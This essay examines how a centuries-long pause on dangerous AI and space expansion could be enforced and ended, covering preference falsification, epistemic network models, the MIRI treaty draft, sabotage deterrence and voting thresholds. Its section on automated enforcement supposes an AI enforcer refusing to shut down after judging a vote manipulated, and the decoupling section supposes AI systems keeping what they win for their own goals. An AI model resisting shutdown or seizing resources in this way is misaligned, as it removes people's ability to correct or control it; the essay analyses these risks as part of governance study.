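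An experiment in Saudi Arabia provides more direct evidence. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that 87 per cent of the young married men they sampled in Riyadh privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others agreed. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of that group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not told. The experiment covered only one opinion in one city, but it shows that people can misjudge their neighbours' views and act differently once they know them.

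Kuran thinks the damage gets worse with time. When people hide an opinion, they also stop giving the arguments for it, so their children never hear those arguments and may sincerely believe what their parents only pretended to. In a long pause, this could produce the contented population that Hanson predicts, even if no one had refuted the case against the pause.

People can lose useful evidence even if they are honest and feel no pressure. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) illustrates this with people who take turns drawing three marbles from a bag in private, then say aloud whether they think the bag is mostly red or mostly blue. Suppose the first three people all say red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out the fourth person's evidence, so she sensibly says red too.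 Nobody after her will learn about her blue marbles. If each person's own evidence points to the truth 70 per cent of the time, and those who are evenly torn follow their own evidence, about 16 per cent of such groups will settle permanently on the wrong answer.

### A community that agrees too soon

Sharing the evidence itself can create another problem, because a few misleading results can turn a whole group away from the better option. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that they already understand well. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so the last two test it while the first two stay with the old treatment. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening.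 When all four share the results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46. All four then use the old treatment, and since using it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 0.56. She would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

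Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. He compared a ring, in which each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone saw all the results. The ring found the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck reached only a few researchers and some of the others kept testing, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

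The ring's advantage over the complete network holds only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) raised the new treatment's success rate to 51 per cent, and the ring's advantage in a group of six shrank to about two percentage points. At 53 per cent it disappeared. The advantage also shrank with larger groups and larger experiments. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring 100 per cent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network took 20.

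If each round took a year and the pause had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a breach, it would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting 20 years but only a 14 per cent chance of lasting 1,977. The ring's extra accuracy would then not be worth the wait, even though a long pause has more time than most research projects. Rosenstock and colleagues advise communities to recruit more researchers or gather more data instead of cutting communication. They accept Zollman's broader point that some disagreement at the start helps a group avoid rejecting a good theory too soon, because it holds across many different models.

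Tests on more realistic groups give the model limited support. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran a similar model on a record of real people's changing contacts. The simulated agents settled on a wrong answer only in the complete network, and only on harder problems. But agents in the real network reached the right answer less often than those in most of the artificial ones. In several laboratory experiments that Zollman reviews, groups searching for solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of one another's work.

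If AI systems did much of the thinking, as some versions of the long reflection assume, they might also agree too soon. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of language models writing scientific proposals and found that dense communication was one cause of premature consensus. The models' ideas stayed more varied when each model wrote alone first or worked in a separate subgroup, and judged quality differed only modestly.

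In all these models and experiments, some answers are better than others by a standard everyone shares. People in a long pause would disagree about the standard, and a moral argument has no measurable success rate. The closest parallel to the treatment that Zollman's researchers abandoned is probably a way of life. If every society gave one up, nobody could observe its benefits any longer, just as the researchers learned nothing more about the treatment.

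### Different societies and free movement

MacAskill's remedy in *What We Owe the Future* is to keep societies different from one another and let people move between them fairly freely. If many people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better for them. Moving takes effort, so it is more convincing evidence than a survey answer.

Larks accepts that emigration is strong evidence of what people want but objects that it can reward parasitic societies. Suppose one society raises many children and another raises none but is slightly more pleasant. The children grow up and move to the second. Judged by migration, the second society looks better, even though it could not survive without the first. A society could also be pleasant because it is good at extorting money from its neighbours.

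MacAskill also wants to prevent any culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, and suggests that this might require limits on a country's population. Larks points out that such a limit would close the most attractive countries to migrants, which would destroy the evidence that migration was meant to provide. People might also rush to enter a country just before it reached its limit. MacAskill compares the limit to antitrust law, but Larks replies that antitrust law forbids only unfair ways of becoming a monopoly.

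The parties could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting armies and launch sites instead of populations. A deeper problem is that migrants choose what is good for themselves. Free workers may flock to a rich society that keeps slaves. The slaves cannot leave, and animals and future generations have no say. Migration can reveal that a society treats its own citizens badly, but it would not reliably reveal the moral errors that MacAskill most wants to avoid.

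Separate societies may also stop believing one another. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) changes Zollman's model so that researchers treat other people's evidence as uncertain, and this distrust can split a community into lasting camps. Societies that lived differently for centuries would therefore need to let outsiders collect evidence about them. Otherwise, each might dismiss the others' findings as propaganda.

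### Safe forms of rivalry

Christiano suggests keeping some kinds of competition that do little harm. He would much rather see states compete to be great places to live than fight wars. This competition would put states with some bad beliefs at a disadvantage, since a government that misunderstood medicine or farming would have sicker or poorer citizens than its neighbours. It would also preserve some of the practical discipline that Larks fears losing.

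The prize for the winning state must not make it easier to break the pause. If that state attracted most of the world's engineers and tax revenue, it would gain the means to launch probes. Prestige is a safer prize, and governments could compete for it by publishing forecasts of what their policies would do. An independent body could score the forecasts, so that leaders who were often wrong would lose standing but not territory. This would test judgement about facts, not values, but people who regularly discover that they were wrong about facts may be more willing to consider that they are wrong about values.

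### Secret ballots

A regular secret ballot on the pause would address preference falsification. Opponents could vote against it without their neighbours knowing, and everyone would learn the true level of dissent, much as the men in Riyadh did. In the village where only one person spoke, the count would show ten votes against. If support were falling, yearly results would show the decline gradually instead of all at once.

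Secret voting also helps with honest mistakes, provided people record their own judgement before they hear anyone else's. In the marble example, about 16 per cent of groups whose members speak in turn settle on the wrong answer. If 101 people with equally good and independent evidence vote at the same time, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. But people who grew up with the same schoolbooks might all make the same error.

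A ballot records people's opinions but not their reasons. If Kuran is right that people forget arguments they never hear, a secret vote held after 200 years of silence might show sincere and nearly unanimous support for the pause. Regular ballots therefore have to start early, while people still remember the case against the pause.

### Paying for opposition

Somebody could be paid to keep arguing that case. Zollman discusses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's proposal to reward scientists for working on theories that most of their colleagues reject, but is uneasy about asking scientists to pursue ideas they believe are false. In a moral debate, hired opponents might also argue badly, or avoid any argument strong enough to embarrass whoever pays them.

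Real opponents look more useful. A study of Wikipedia compared articles by the political leanings of their editors. As the editors of political articles became more polarised, the odds that an article would move into a higher quality category rose almost 19-fold, according to Reasons to be Cheerful, an online magazine. For articles on science and social issues, the odds roughly doubled. The quality ratings came from Wikipedia. Editors also choose what to work on, so good articles may attract both sides rather than improve because of them. Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* that a mix of ideas should help only where the differences matter to the task. Wikipedia's editors also have to agree on a single text, whereas two funded camps could publish separate reports and ignore each other.

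Permanent opposition has drawbacks too. Wu and O’Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists' approaches diverse can delay agreement on a successful theory. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) compared temporary with permanent dissent in groups of language models. Temporary dissent worked better with one model, but with another it helped only when the models revised their beliefs as well as varying their answers.

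If the enforcer decided when to stop funding an opposing view, it could cut off its critics just as they became inconvenient. A fixed formula would be safer. Each camp could choose its own researchers and receive money in proportion to its support in the secret ballot, with a guaranteed minimum. If support for launching probes fell from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, its advocates might still get 5 per cent of the research budget. This would waste a little money if they were wrong, but anyone who began to doubt the pause could still find people who knew the arguments against it.

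## Who enforces the pause and who restrains the enforcer

A formula that guarantees money for critics works only if the enforcer has to obey it. An enforcer strong enough to stop a great power from launching probes could probably ignore a budget rule too, and there might be nobody else strong enough to make it comply.

Stocker sees a paradox in this worry, because people would have to create the enforcer before the reflection that ought to judge it. He argues that removing the danger of nuclear war alone would require a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People might later regret such decisions, as they now regret the damage industry has done to the environment, and he suspects that some political changes would be harder to repair than that damage.

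The paradox gets worse as the temptation to defect grows, because the enforcer then needs more force and more information, and both make it harder to remove. But creating an enforcer is irreversible only if its creators give up the means to remove it. A team of inspectors with no soldiers or independent income would have to go home once its funders stopped paying, whereas a world army that had disarmed everyone else could stay indefinitely. Stocker's objection is therefore much stronger against some designs than others.

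### A world government

A world government could enforce a pause the way states enforce their own laws. Its police would look for forbidden launchers and laboratories and arrest the people who ran them, so it would not have to threaten a whole country with war. Elections, courts and a constitution could protect people who wanted to end the pause.

If those protections failed, dissidents would have nowhere to go. People who oppose a national dictatorship can flee abroad and publish from there, and other states can pressure the dictator. In 1795, Kant preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy partly because he expected the monarchy to become a "soulless despotism".

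The handover of power is another difficulty, as American and Soviet diplomats found in 1946. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. No state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto, and the plan was never adopted. In any such handover, either the strongest state disarms before it can rely on the new authority, or everyone else submits to an authority that the strongest state could still overpower.

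### A treaty with an inspection agency

A treaty can leave states and their armies in place and add only inspectors and rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. It is a plan for a halt rather than a long pause, but a long pause treaty would need similar institutions.

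Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their territory from building it, and not to impede reasonable measures against it elsewhere. Article II makes violations easier to prove by letting officials assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The Council appoints the head of that body for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. Its members also provide all the funding.

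Articles IV to VII regulate training runs and chips. Training runs between 10²² operations and the prohibited level of 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared building, though private owners may keep their chips. States update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The Council may also cap chip production so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave. Inspectors watch the declared clusters continuously, and if they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

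Articles VIII and IX limit research, and Article X sets out how members look for secret projects. Members' own intelligence services do much of the searching, and the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. People who report violations can claim asylum, and they and their families are protected from retaliation. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the host must open within 24 hours.

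But the Council must first approve the visit by consensus, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this article is modelled, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

Article XI gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this does not settle the matter, the Council judges the case and can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. The draft provides no court, and if the consensus rule applies to verdicts too, either of the two leading powers could block a ruling against itself.

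Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must publicly explain its purpose and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action only after it has been taken.

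A peaceful inspection therefore needs both leading powers to consent, whereas one state can decide alone to strike. Suppose each power recognises 90 per cent of real violations, mistakes 10 per cent of innocent projects for violations, and judges independently of the other.

| Rule | Real violations acted on | Innocent projects acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers must agree | 81 per cent | 1 per cent |
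| Either power may act alone | 99 per cent | 19 per cent |

A more sensible rule would let either power order an inspection, since a mistaken one does little harm, and require both to agree to a planned strike. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They prefer to write down when force is acceptable, partly because an explicit threat deters better. That is a fair reason for Article XII, but it does not explain why inspection should be harder to authorise.

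Article XIII covers the safety tests whose results officials may keep secret. Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty by itself, while the other members may only make suggestions. Article XV lets a state leave after 12 months' notice, but the state must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards, so leaving the treaty does not free it from the ban.

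No article of the agreement protects its critics, so they would depend on the laws of their own countries. Scher and colleagues argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, which is a good reason to accept some new powers. But it doesn't justify leaving out a clause on free speech, since such a clause would not hinder the inspectors.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system with no central enforcer. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it and states will break treaties that no one backs with force. They call their alternative "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If one state tried to gain an overwhelming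 lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the state to keep or lose control of its AI, since either outcome would threaten them.

In this design, spies detect a violation and rival states punish it by corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

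The design partly avoids Stocker's paradox because it creates no new authority. It also doesn't require controls on what citizens say, although a government that feared sabotage might treat critics of its AI programme as possible foreign agents.

The history of sabotage against nuclear programmes is not very encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. That delayed Iran's programme but did not end it, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

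*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts the same kind of escalation for AI. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attack, and a rival would have to tolerate the project or risk a war. The paper describes this kind of deterrence as dangerously unstable.

The length of the pause makes this worse. Suppose each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a state mistakes a permitted project for a forbidden one and attacks it, and that one such attack in ten leads to a major war. A war of this kind is then more likely than not over a thousand years. Threats of sabotage might sustain a pause for a decade while diplomats negotiated something better, but they are a poor way to sustain one for centuries.

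### Automated enforcement

Enforcers have always depended on people, who sometimes refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building where the coup's opponents had gathered, and the coup soon collapsed. Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may change course.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual job as well as people, could remove these sources of change. An institution would record its goals in great detail and store many digital copies. AI systems that understood the goals would carry them out, even in situations the founders had not imagined. The same systems would run the police and the armed forces, so no rebellion or foreign attack could succeed. Such an institution could pursue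 its original goals for millions of years, possibly far longer.

Digital copies make errors easy to correct. If a single copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between one check and the next, it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 checks. With seven independent copies, each check can repair the corrupted ones as long as most are intact, and the chance that four or more fail between the same two checks is about one in three million. Human institutions have no comparable way to restore their founders' intentions.

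An automated enforcer could maintain a pause for 10,000 years without corruption or neglect, but it could also maintain it forever. *What is lock in* quotes an interview in which Finnveden uses the term lock-in for anything that will very probably stay true for a very long time. Lock-in in this broad sense need not be bad. People might try to lock in only a short list of forbidden acts and a requirement that the enforcer shut down whenever a large majority asks.

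But the system would have to judge whether the majority was genuine. If it concluded that somebody had manipulated the voters, it could refuse to shut down, and nobody could overrule it. A long pause is also supposed to forbid AI that nobody can correct, so using such a system to enforce the pause would violate it. A pause of the kind Ord describes could use only weaker systems, such as one that sorts satellite images and sends any alarm to a person.

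Goldstein and Salib doubt that this kind of lock-in would come about. They point out that the argument assumes a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest, and that no such institution has ever existed. Liberal democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to prevent one, so it is unclear why their members would agree to it. This doubt is reasonable for ordinary politics, but a long pause would give people an unusual motive to agree, because each party would fear that another was about to act first.

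### Competition without a pause

Christiano proposes decoupling, in which each person or group would let AI systems that stayed loyal to them compete on their behalf. These systems would earn money, acquire territory and protect their owners while the owners took their time working out what they wanted. Once they knew, the owners would tell the AI how to use what it had gained. The proposal needs no ban on competition, which Christiano thinks would be hard to achieve because it would mean stopping every military conflict and every kind of economic growth that might later give somebody an advantage.

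Under decoupling, each party's own AI detects and punishes violations. Dissent is fairly safe as long as that AI can shield its owner's community from the struggle outside. But decoupling requires loyal and very capable AI from the start. If the systems pursued goals of their own, they would keep whatever they won. Decoupling also doesn't prevent irreversible acts. People could keep control of their opinions but lose control of events if, for example, an AI started a war or claimed a galaxy for its owner.

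The results of the competition can also distort the debate. Suppose two people will compete for a fortune of 100, and each has an even chance of getting 90 or 10. Beforehand, both might agree to split it equally. Once one of them has the 90, that person has no selfish reason to share. Christiano suggests that they could avoid learning who was winning until they had reached an agreement, or that the winner could later use a simulation to work out what they would have agreed to. He admits that these ideas are strange, and neither would help if the winner no longer cared about fairness.

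Goldstein and Salib would have no pause and would keep markets and elected governments. They think liberal society has already been reflecting for centuries. Governments would hand out property rights in space, even to whoever arrived first, and trade would move resources to the people who could use them best. If a company became too powerful, voters could get the government to break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. An AI that had done millions of years of moral thinking in an hour could publish its conclusions and argue for them, but would have no special power to impose them.

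Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that voters can correct errors. Voters often know too little to choose the best policy, but they can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without bloodshed. This protects dissent better than any of the other designs, since somebody always has an interest in publicising the rulers' mistakes. Goldstein and Salib use an invented comparison to show the danger of grander plans. If a group that seized power had a 20 per cent chance of achieving half of the best possible future, the expected value of its plan would be 10 per cent of that future, far less than that of a liberal society certain to achieve 45 per cent.

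Elections cannot undo an irreversible mistake. Voters could punish a government that let a company launch self-replicating probes, but they could not recall the probes. Goldstein and Salib also say that their case does not depend much on moral progress, because markets can satisfy people's preferences even when people are selfish. But markets also satisfied the customers of slave plantations, so this argument is unlikely to reassure anyone who shares MacAskill's worry about undiscovered moral errors.

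| Design | Who detects | Who punishes | Protection for dissent | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government | Its police and inspectors | Its courts and police | Its constitution and elections | A tyranny that no outside power can challenge |
| Treaty with inspectors | Inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Member states | National law | Leading powers shield themselves or strike alone |
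| Threats of sabotage | Rivals' spies | Rival states | National law, weakened by secrecy | A false alarm or a well-defended project leads to war |
| Automated enforcement | AI systems | AI systems | Whatever the designers included | A mistake in the goals becomes permanent |
| Decoupling | Each party's own AI | Each party's own AI | Isolation from the competition | Disloyal AI, or a winner who dictates terms |
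| Liberal institutions | Police, press and voters | Courts and elections | Free speech and rival parties | An irreversible act that voters cannot undo |

A treaty looks like the best starting point for a long pause, because its members could build up the enforcement agency in stages and would keep enough power to dismantle it. But the MIRI draft barely restrains its two leading members, and a treaty meant to last for centuries would need to restrain them as well as the agency.

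### Restraints on the enforcer

Supporters of a strong enforcer can object that restraints take time. A court that needs two months to decide cannot stop a machine that takes one month to build. Giving the enforcer quick powers over machines and slow ones over people would avoid much of this conflict. Inspectors who wrongly switch off a data centre for ten days can compensate the owner, but if police wrongly detain a movement's leaders for the last ten days before a vote, no payment can give the movement its campaign back. The enforcer could therefore seal a suspected machine at once and defend the order in court afterwards, but it would need permission before restricting anyone's liberty, money or publications.

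The enforcer's mandate would cover only the listed acts and the equipment they require. It would not use words such as "encourage" or "undermine", and the enforcer could not add to the list on its own. A separate body, with its own staff and income, would run the ballots, research funds and public debates, so the enforcer could not cut their budgets or cancel meetings when it was losing the argument.

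Another safeguard would be to require rival blocs to authorise any serious measure together. This works well when the target is useful to one bloc but badly when both dislike it, as two governments might dislike a movement that criticised both. Goldstein and Salib describe a theory of political survival in which leaders reward the people whose support they need. Leaders who need only a few supporters can most easily reward them with private favours, while those who need millions do better to provide things that benefit everyone. By that reasoning, an agency head who answered to two governments could keep the job by suppressing the critics of both. A larger council, including some states with no stake in AI or space, would make such a bargain harder to strike.

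People also need a court that the enforcer does not control. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of suspected supporters of terrorism. Governments froze his assets without showing him any evidence or giving him a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's order against him because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The Security Council later created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and the Council took Kadi off the list in 2012. An independent court helped him, but he waited 11 years to be removed, and a movement facing a vote would need an answer within days.

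The enforcer's own staff may be the only people who know that it has lied. The MIRI draft offers generous protection to anyone who reports a violation of the agreement or a serious risk of extinction, but an employee who revealed that the agency was exaggerating a danger might not qualify. The protection should explicitly cover people who report abuses by the enforcer, and their reports should go to the court or to rival blocs, since the agency could bury complaints about itself.

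Finally, someone has to check the inspectors. American officials said in January 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which supported Iraq's complaint that inspections exposed it to attack. The MIRI draft partly guards against this by giving the United States and China the same information and letting each run its own checks, so that neither has to trust the agency. Every other member still has to trust one of those two countries.

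The power to dismiss an enforcer can be abused too. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the head of the agency that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, of mismanagement and led a campaign against him. Member states voted him out. In 2003 an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post. A fixed term, with removal only after a court finds misconduct, would protect an honest director better than the recall clause in the MIRI draft.

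### When the enforcer calls its critics defectors

Suppose a pause is in its thirty-first year. A lawful movement to end the ban on one kind of AI is gaining support, and a vote is due in 90 days. The enforcer announces that the movement is a front for defectors and that its members have secretly linked 12 chips at each of three sites, for a total of 36, which is over the limit of 16. The enforcer asks to switch off the chips, freeze the movement's money and detain its leaders.

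The first safeguard is that the enforcer may act only against listed acts. The cluster is the only part of the accusation that involves one, so the movement's speeches and growing support are irrelevant. The enforcer may seal the cluster's 36 chips immediately, which does the movement little harm. The separate debating body keeps the vote on schedule and continues to give the movement its share of funds and airtime.

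The enforcer now needs both blocs to approve the freeze and the arrests. Both governments find the movement a nuisance, so both agree, and the need for joint authorisation fails to protect it. The case goes to the court, which has to hear it within a week. The court's experts, some of whom the movement nominated, visit the three sites. They find 12 chips at each and no sign that the sites ever worked together. On the tenth day the judge releases the leaders and the money, and the movement still has 80 days to campaign.

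The court was able to stop the enforcer in this case only because the mandate had made the dispute about objects that experts could examine. If the law had also banned "preparing to defect", the enforcer could have accused the leaders of a secret intention, and the experts would have had nothing to inspect.

A more ruthless enforcer would plant the evidence. Suppose it moves 24 chips from its store of confiscated hardware to one of the sites before the experts arrive. They count 36 in one place, and an honest judge convicts. The movement's defence now depends on the driver who delivered the crates, if the driver dares to speak, or on outside auditors who count the store and find it 24 chips short. The auditors can prove where the chips came from only if somebody outside the agency has a copy of the register that lists the chips' serial numbers. If the enforcer keeps the only copy, it can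 delete the entries and will probably get away with it.

Under the MIRI draft as written, where only states can bring complaints, the movement would do much worse.

The restraints are most useful when different people control them. Suppose each of the six has an even chance of failing to stop an abuse. If they fail independently, all six fail together less than 2 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that one faction has captured all of them, the chance that they all fail rises to more than 11 per cent. A seventh restraint would then reduce that chance by less than one percentage point, so it would be better to work on preventing any one faction from controlling both the court and the auditors.

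### When the enforcer breaks the pause

The enforcer is better placed to defect than any other party. It knows where the sensors are and which sites nobody has visited recently. It may hold confiscated machines, and some of its staff have read the banned methods. Everyone else would also ask the enforcer whether a violation was taking place.

If the enforcer itself breaks the pause, all three terms in the earlier rule for stopping a violation, D + R < B, become less favorable to the other parties. Detection and response both take longer because the enforcer controls them, and the breakout time may be very short. An enforcer that had gathered a million chips in its own buildings could finish in three days a training run that would take a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips about 290 days, if it could make the million chips work together equally well.

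Such an enforcer might not see itself as a defector, because its officials could believe that somebody else was secretly building a forbidden AI and that only a similar system could find it in time. The Allied scientists who feared a German atomic bomb reasoned similarly. The rules should therefore make no exception for defensive purposes.

The simplest precaution is to give the enforcer as little as possible to misuse. Chips can stay with their owners in many countries, as the MIRI draft largely allows, while inspectors only monitor the chips. Officials can destroy confiscated machines in front of witnesses instead of storing them. Each bloc can place its own people inside the agency and rotate them often.

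Hardware locks could restrain the enforcer further. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option they left out of their draft, chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their permission. If the enforcer's own computers had such locks, the other parties could shut them down without using force. The number of refusals needed to stop the chips would have to be chosen carefully, because a party could refuse in bad faith. Suppose five parties hold keys and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing in bad faith in a given year. The enforcer would lose its computers in about 23 per cent of years if one refusal were enough, and in about 2 per cent if two were needed.

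Locks do not help against an enforcer with soldiers. To stop one, the parties need forces of their own, and those forces would also help them to defect. They can ease this problem through their choice of the balance of strength. Suppose the enforcer has a strength of 40 and each of five parties has 15. The enforcer can stop one or two defectors, but any three parties together have 45 and could overthrow it. Those three could also end the pause by force whenever they agreed to. The example is also simplified, because the combined strength of real armies is not just the sum of their separate strengths.

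## Renewing, changing and ending the pause

If any three of five parties can overthrow the enforcer, those three can end the pause whenever they agree to. Everyone else needs a lawful way to end it, because debate about the pause is open only if it can change the rule. Without a lawful way, opponents could argue for centuries, persuade nearly all of humanity and still be unable to end the pause.

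The rules for ending a pause can fail by making it permanent or by letting it lapse too early. Hanson describes the first failure. If ending the pause takes a strong consensus, any small group can veto every proposal to end it, and people used to a static world would have little reason to give up that veto. Some of his readers replied that even endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future shaped only by economic pressure. They may be right, but that doesn't show that an endless pause is better than one people can end. The second failure happens when too few parties vote to renew the pause, so it lapses before anyone has settled anything and whoever is readiest to act decides for everyone.

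### What happens if the parties cannot agree

Suppose 20 blocs vote on a proposal, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9. The probability that all 20 agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, while the probability that at least 15 (three-quarters) agree is about 99 per cent. A unanimity rule would therefore probably block a proposal even when nearly every bloc supports it, so the pause would probably continue if ending it required unanimity, and lapse if renewing it required unanimity.

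A three-quarters rule still favours the default when opinion is divided. If each of the 20 blocs is as likely to want the pause as not, the chance that at least 15 will vote for a particular side is only about 2 per cent. A pause that needs three-quarters to end it will then survive about 98 per cent of such votes, and a pause that needs three-quarters to renew it will lapse in about 98 per cent of them, even though the blocs have the same opinions in both cases.

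Frequent renewals also endanger a popular pause. If each bloc has a 90 per cent chance of supporting each renewal, and three-quarters of blocs must agree to renew the pause every ten years, it has an 89 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals but only a 32 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

The same events and allies influence real blocs, so their votes are not independent. Suppose four votes in five happen in calm times, when each bloc agrees with probability 0.98, and the fifth happens during a crisis, when each agrees with probability 0.58. Each bloc's average probability of agreeing is still 0.9.

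| How the votes are related | All 20 agree | At least 15 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 per cent | 99 per cent |
| A shared crisis affects one vote in five | 53 per cent | 82 per cent |
| All blocs always vote alike | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

Here correlation makes unanimity much easier to reach and a three-quarters majority somewhat harder. But if one bloc will never agree, unanimity is impossible, while the other 19, voting independently, would still provide the necessary 15 votes 96 per cent of the time. Six permanent opponents could also block a three-quarters vote.

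Each bloc's votes are also correlated over time. If the blocs formed their opinions afresh every ten years, a proposal with a 12 per cent chance would pass after about 80 years on average. If they never changed their minds, a proposal that failed once would fail every time.

Wrongly ending the pause is worse than wrongly renewing it, because people can reverse a wrong renewal at the next vote but may be unable to recall the probes once they are launched. This is a good reason to make the pause harder to end than to continue, but not to require unanimity to end it, because then a wrong renewal might be permanent too.

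One compromise is a voting threshold that falls over time. Suppose that each bloc wants to end the pause with probability 0.7. If ending it takes 18 of the 20 votes in the first century, a proposal has a 4 per cent chance of passing. If it takes 15 in the second century, the chance is 42 per cent, and if it takes 12 in the third, it is 89 per cent. The falling threshold would give opponents of the pause a reason to wait instead of defecting, and supporters a reason to negotiate while they still had a veto. The parties could also require two votes ten years apart, so that a brief panic could not end the pause.

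### Choosing when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed term, such as 200 years, after which the pause ends unless the parties renew it. Nobody could manipulate the date by pretending to hold an opinion, and a minority could not extend the pause by blocking a vote. But the founders would have to guess how long moral inquiry takes, and guesses already range from centuries to a million years. A known end date can also start a race. If a launcher takes ten years to build, every party that distrusts its rivals will want to start building in year 190. A party that is losing the argument could also wait for the term to expire instead of responding.

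The parties could instead wait for people's moral views to converge, as MacAskill hopes they would. But if there is no moral truth to find, they might wait forever. Fear or a few misleading results could also produce agreement too early. A less demanding rule would let people who still disagreed about what was good end the pause once they had agreed on a way to pursue their different aims side by side.

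In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai implies a stricter condition for ending the pause. He thinks people are too flawed to handle extremely powerful technology, as well as having had too little time to think. The pause would last until they had corrected those flaws, which he accepts might never happen. If he is right about the flaws, any rule based on time or agreement could end the pause too early. But the same flawed people would have to certify that they had improved, and he offers no test they could apply.

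Another proposal is to continue the pause for as long as people are still changing their minds in response to new information and arguments. Once they stop, further debate would presumably teach them little. But a group that wants the pause to last can feign doubt. If the pause ends only when fewer than 2 per cent of people change their answers in a yearly survey, 3 per cent of the population can prolong it indefinitely by switching their answers every year.

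A group that wants to end the pause can feign certainty, but this works less well because its members can hide only their own changes of mind. If 10 per cent of people would honestly change their answers, but two-fifths of the population pretend that they never would, the survey will still record 6 per cent changing them. Four-fifths would have to pretend for the figure to fall to 2 per cent. A rule of this kind therefore lets a tiny minority veto ending the pause.

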